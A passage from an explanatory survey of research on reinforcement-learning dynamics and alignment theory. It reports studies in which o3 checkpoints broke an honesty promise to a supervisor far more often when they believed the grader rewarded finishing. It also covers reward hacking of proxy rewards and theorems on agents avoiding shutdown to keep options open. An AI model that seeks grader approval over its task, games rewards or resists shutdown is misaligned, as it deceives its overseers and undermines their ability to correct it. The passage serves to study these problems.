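*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments,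 such as reward-seeking. This is a problem for developers because they usually correct unwanted behaviour by training on more varied tasks.

### Whose preferences o3 followed

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do the task well whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe about their graders. The paper studies versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

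The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Giving the leadership the opposite preference mattered because, in earlier trials that described only one party's wishes, models tended to conclude that everyone else wanted the same thing.

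Both copies then did a coding task in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. They broke it at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the earlier ones did. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and the leadership, the results changed little during training.

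The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please one party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained in reward hacking. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The honesty result is limited because it compares only two versions of one model on one task. In the early version, both sets of documents also had the unintended effect of making broken promises less common, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the numbers do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

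The o3 result shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it may not always do so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Shorter or less varied training could explain the difference, as the toy model would predict, but so could many other things.

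### Rewarding good behaviour directly

The replicator equation also predicts that a good trait will spread if it receives more reward than average, so developers can try to design rewards that favor good traits. Reflection did this for factual questions by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for admitting not knowing. A model with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.3 on average if it guesses and 0.5 if it declines, so training makes declining more common. If only correct answers were rewarded, guessing would always have the higher average reward. Before this training, when Beam reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 12% after the training.

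In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether such training improves behaviour in general. They created conversations that call for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited really exists, and the model should withdraw the claim. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary training run. The resulting model did better than one trained only on ordinary data in 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit, and significantly worse in three. Across all 53, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average.

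The improvement spread across subjects. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. When the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement in any of the ten evaluations they checked.

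The gains also partly survived attempts to undo them. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. When the researchers instead trained models to give bad medical advice, the new model's scores on broader evaluations fell much less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

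An increase in refusals explains some of the gain but not most of it. The new model refused 2.7% of ordinary requests, up from 1.5%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered. The average gain was smaller, 3.6 points, on evaluations built from real user traffic. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

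Reward-seeking could produce the same pattern. If a model learned from the health conversations that graders now favour honesty, it would also become more honest in coding tests. To help settle this, a developer could use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach two copies of the new model opposite beliefs about what graders reward and see whether the good behaviour survives in both.

### Theorems about training on preferences and self-judgments

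A few theorems deal with training methods closer to those that developers use. An early example concerns direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer minus the amount by which it has raised that of the rejected one. DPO minimises the average of

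ln(1 + exp(−βm))

where β is a positive constant. The model ranks a pair correctly, by this measure, if m is above zero. In 2024, Shawn Im and Yixuan Li proved a guarantee on training accuracy, the share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly.

The simplest case shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose every answer is a single word, and training changes only the network's last layer. The earlier layers then turn each question into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and m is a weighted sum of these features. The loss is convex in the weights, so it has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. Each wrongly ranked pair adds at least ln 2 (about 0.69) to the total loss, so with 1,000 pairs, an average loss below 0.00069 means the model ranks every pair correctly. Gradient descent reaches such a loss if some choice of weights ranks every pair correctly.

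This is a "reach" theorem about the training pairs. It does not show that the model ranks new pairs correctly or that people's preferences were wise. Im and Li also found that a model learns a preference sooner when the preferred and rejected answers are easier to tell apart. It could therefore learn a subtle preference, perhaps for honesty over a pleasing half-truth, later than an obvious one.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* studies models that train repeatedly on their own judgments. It first proves a limit on what one round can achieve, and this limit depends heavily on the quality of the starting model. But over many rounds, the starting model's influence on the error bound shrinks exponentially. If each round halved that influence, ten rounds would reduce it to about a thousandth. The error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so four times as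 many samples would halve it. This resembles the map for successive versions of a corrigible system, with k below 1 and an e that falls as the data grow.

That is a strong guarantee, but it is for reaching a model that is stable and consistent with its own judgments, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives a popular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If it scores answers by how probable it finds them, training on those scores makes the wrong answer even more common. Self-rewarding can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but it needs an outside source of truth to correct a shared mistake.

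The self-rewarding theorem's linear setting again keeps the features fixed, so training changes only their weights. A full Transformer computes its features in many layers, and training usually changes all of them. The loss is then no longer convex, and features that were useful for a proof at the start of training may be different by the end. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements of such a change in its model Claude Fable 5, which represented tasks that are easy to hack differently from tasks that are hard to hack. That difference grew during training. A theorem with fixed features does not cover this kind of change, in which a model develops a new internal basis for reward-seeking as it trains.

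## Results that say good states are rare or hard to verify

Some theorems about learning systems appear to show that nobody can verify good behaviour, and others that safe systems are too rare for training to find. Most of these results are correct, but they usually rule out less than they seem to.

### No test works for every program

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

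*The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* applies limits on verifying programs to AI. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints a certain password. For any program A, we could build a new program that runs A with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if A halts, so the checker would reveal whether A halts, which contradicts Turing's result. A similar construction works for every other property that the theorem covers.

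Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of checking for it afterwards, and that the architecture should also guarantee that the system always halts.

Designing a program so that its properties can be proved is a sensible response, because a developer needs to verify only that program, not every possible program. For example, a developer can put any program inside a wrapper that deletes the password from its output and stops it after a million steps. The combined program provably halts and never prints the password, whatever the inner program does. Halting is a weak guarantee by itself, since a system can do a lot of harm before it stops. *On Formally Undecidable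 Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also warns against reading Rice's theorem as a claim about every particular case.

A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting every program that it cannot prove safe. It then rejects some safe programs but never accepts an unsafe one. The gatekeeper in Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI plan works this way. Statistical tests are also possible, because they only estimate how often a system fails.

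For language models, time is a more serious obstacle to verification than undecidability. A model that reads at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Rice's theorem does not apply, because a finite set of inputs can in principle be checked one by one, but no computer could ever finish checking this many.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a theorem showing that it can be computationally hard to verify that a system is safe. A logical formula with m yes-or-no variables can define a system that acts safely only on the inputs that make the formula true. This system is perfectly safe if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Checking this is coNP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in which one counterexample is enough to prove that the answer is no. No known fast method works for every formula. A single unsafe input makes the error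 rate at least 2⁻ᵐ, so the theorem also covers any error tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ, which is about one in a billion for m = 30.

At larger tolerances, such as one in a thousand, ordinary random testing is fast enough. The theorem also concerns the hardest formulas, and a developer can choose a design with a short proof of safety.

### Most goals favour staying in the game

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to non-optimal agents whose decision-making is retargetable, meaning that a change of goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

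Their smallest example is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes. Pac-Man can let a ghost kill him at once, or stay alive and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is the best in the other four. Each order that favours death can be turned into two that favour survival, by swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or with that of the apple.

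The general theorem extends this count. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. A decision procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every goal that leads to A has n rearranged versions that lead to B, with no version counted twice. For such a procedure, at least n times as many rearrangements of any goal lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. For an agent that picks the best of 1,000 outcomes, only one of which is shutdown, n is 999.

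Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are more retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an older method called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward. A method that can explore a few more rooms will fetch a sword from one of them if the sword earns more reward than the key in the first room. Developers want this flexibility because it lets them train a system for many tasks, but it also makes the theorem apply.

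The count gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, but training may not, so the count is not the probability that training produces a goal that favours staying on. With 1,000 outcomes, 99.9% of rearrangements favour staying on. The theorem would still be true if 99% of training runs produced a goal that favours shutdown, and the agents from those runs would accept shutdown.

Trained neural networks often do well on new questions, although a similar count would imply that they can hardly ever generalise. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 new yes-or-no questions is entirely right. Networks often do well because training does not pick among these ways at random. The goals training favours depend on the rewards and the starting point, as the replicator equation illustrates.

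Turner now thinks such counts are almost no evidence about what training will produce, and says he spent thousands of misdirected hours proving these theorems. He thinks his mistake was to treat reward as the trained agent's goal, when reward only determines how training changes the agent. The 2022 paper already makes this point in a footnote, and states that its results do not prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world. Turner still worries about people who deliberately build autonomous agents and give them large projects.

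Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for the effect of training. They assume that the agent learns a goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This makes the result more relevant here, but the proof relies on simplifying assumptions about which of the consistent goals training selects.

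The count also depends on how one describes the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The objection that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland states also undermines the original argument about shutdown, because it implies that the agent's goals are not arbitrary rearrangements of utilities.

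Thorstad adds that the theorems define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is different from power over people. Even an agent that wants to save whales benefits from keeping its options open. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it. He argues that predicting a catastrophe therefore requires showing that the agent would disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

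*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited version of the claim. It finds that power is useful for a wide range of goals under several formal definitions, but that this is more likely to predict an agent's behaviour if the agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That is plausible, since a little extra power may not be worth what an agent gives up to get it, while near-absolute power would let the agent pursue almost any goal without compromise. The theorems are therefore a good reason to test capable agents for power-seeking, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

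### Whether safe parameters have zero volume

Yao makes the stronger claim that the safe parameter settings of a neural network have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. A random starting point would then be safe with probability zero, and Yao argues that a typical training path would never reach a safe setting either.

The claim that safe settings have zero volume can be true if safety must be perfect. Suppose a system has a single parameter w between −1 and 1, and its error is |w|. Only w = 0 is perfect, and a single point has zero length. But if we tolerate an error of up to 0.01, every w from −0.01 to 0.01 is acceptable, a range of length 0.02. More generally, if the error varies continuously with the parameters and some setting has an error below the tolerance, then all settings close enough to it also have errors below the tolerance,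 and together they have positive volume.

Yao's Theorem B.1 is meant to extend the measure-zero result to every positive tolerance ε, but its proof contains a mistake. The proof starts with a stricter tolerance δ < ε for which the safe set has measure zero, then places the safe set for ε inside the safe set for δ. The inclusion should go the other way, because every system with an error of at most 0.001 also has an error of at most 0.01. The result for δ therefore implies nothing about the volume of the safe set for ε. The proof also takes δ from a lemma that does not appear in the paper.

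A separate proof in the paper uses a safety margin that must be at least some minimum. Yao argues that a tiny change in the parameters can always push the margin below the minimum, but this is only true for settings already at the minimum. For example, if the margin is 0.3, the minimum is 0.1, and the margin changes by at most 5 times the distance the parameters move, then every setting within a distance of 0.04 is still safe.

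The paper's own experiment also conflicts with the claim. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 0.01. If the safe set had no volume, the expected number would be zero.

Even a tiny safe set can be easy to reach. Suppose a system has 1,000 parameters between −1 and 1, and is safe if all of them are within 0.01 of zero. The safe fraction is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so random search would almost certainly never find it. But gradient descent on half the sum of the squared parameters, with a step size of 0.1, multiplies every parameter by 0.9 each step. It reaches the safe set within 44 steps from any starting point.

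Yao's theorem about training paths does not cover this possibility because it takes as an axiom that training paths avoid thin sets. Real alignment is much harder than the example because nobody has a loss that measures the distance to the safe set, but that obstacle has nothing to do with the set's volume.

Yao also counts the systems that answer yes or no to every input of m bits. For m = 4 there are 16 inputs and 65,536 possible systems. Safe systems are rare if only one of these is safe, but half of them are safe if safety requires a particular answer to only one of the 16 inputs. Bengio's team use a different count to argue that dangerous predictors are rare. We can't tell from either count which systems training will produce.

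Yao makes a stronger case that the tolerance may have to be very small. A system that makes 1,000 decisions per second with an error rate of one in a billion makes an error every 11.6 days on average. If any error could be catastrophic, that rate is too high, and confirming even that rate would take about three billion error-free trials.

### Mistakes in the reward

The power-seeking theorems are about arbitrary changes to a goal. But developers usually have a proxy reward that is roughly right, and they need to know how much harm its errors can do.

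In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises it but lowers the true reward. They proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where either reward rates all policies as equally good.

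Average reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so whenever the true reward and the proxy increase fastest in different directions, some change in behavior raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For example, suppose an assistant spends a share x of its time checking facts and a share y formatting, and is idle for the rest. If the true reward is 2x + y and the proxy is 1.5x + y, then reducing x by 0.1 and increasing y by 0.17 raises the proxy by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.03.

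However, a hackable proxy does not always lead to a bad result. In this example, both rewards are highest when the assistant spends all its time checking facts, so fully optimising the proxy does no harm. Skalse and colleagues also proved that useful unhackable proxies exist if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies.

In 2023, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry to work out when to stop training. If the directions of the two rewards differ by at most θ, any change within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. In the example, θ is about 7°, so changes within 83° are safe, and the harmful change is at 87°. A developer can therefore stop training before the true reward falls, but only with a reliable upper limit on θ.

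Many proxies are reward models, which learn from human judgments. In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model's low average error on the training data does not guarantee a good policy after optimisation. For any average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best policy.

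For example, suppose harmless answers have a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. One in 10,000 answers in the data is harmful and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The average error is 0.0001, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible action in every situation. In the simplest case, with a single choice, the regret is at most the average error divided by the probability of the rarest answer in the data. If that probability is 0.0001, keeping the regret to 0.05 requires an average error of at most 0.05 × 0.0001, or one in 200,000. A language model can give so many different answers that the rarest are far less likely than one in 10,000, so the required error is too small to be practical.

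Fluri and colleagues found that the problem can persist even when developers penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, as they often do. Suppose the reference model gives the harmful answer one time in 10,000. With the usual penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.5/λ). The harmful answer then appears 1.5% of the time if λ is 0.1, and 69% of the time if λ is 0.05.

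It works better to strictly limit how much more often the policy can give any answer than the answer appears in the data. If the limit is a factor of C, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most C times its average error on the data. One way to guarantee this is to draw ten answers from the model that produced the data and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so C is at most 10. In the example, the harmful answer then appears at most 0.1% of the time. The limit restricts how much the policy can improve, but a developer can prove that it holds from the procedure, without knowing where the reward model is wrong. Collecting new ratings of the trained model's answers, as Reflection did for Beam, also helps, because it measures the reward model's error on the answers the model now gives.

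### Agreeing on many values

Human judgments can correct a reward only if people can convey what they want. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. N agents, some human and some AI, discuss M tasks and may start with different priors. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents agree on a task if their expected values for its objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

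Nayebi proved that fully rational agents with unlimited computing power can agree on every task after a number of messages at most proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term arises because the agents start with different priors. Each useful message rules out some possibilities, and after enough messages the agents' remaining beliefs fit a common prior. Scott Aaronson had shown earlier that two agents who start with a common prior can agree on one task in a number of messages that does not depend on D. The difference can be enormous, because D is about 10³⁰ if a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts. For agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, Nayebi's bounds are exponentially worse.

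These are upper bounds for particular communication methods, so a faster method might exist. Nayebi's lower bound, meant to hold for every method, is proportional to MN² log(1/ε) bits and does not contain D. With two agents, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it comes to about 5.5 bits per task. That is less than a megabyte for a million tasks, so the lower bound makes communication impractical only if the number of tasks is extremely large.

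The factor N² in the lower bound also appears too high. In Nayebi's construction, every agent has a number and the objective is proportional to their sum. He adds up the minimum number of bits for every pair of agents, which comes to about 27,000 bits per task for 100 agents. But 99 of them could send their rounded numbers to the last one, which would add them up and send everyone the total, using only about 3,200 bits.

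The dependence on M matters more for alignment. It arises because the construction makes the tasks completely unrelated, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. Human values have more structure than that, so people and AI systems could start by agreeing on a few general rules, much as Nayebi's corrigible assistant has only five scores. For example, a rule against deceiving users settles part of the answer for millions of tasks.
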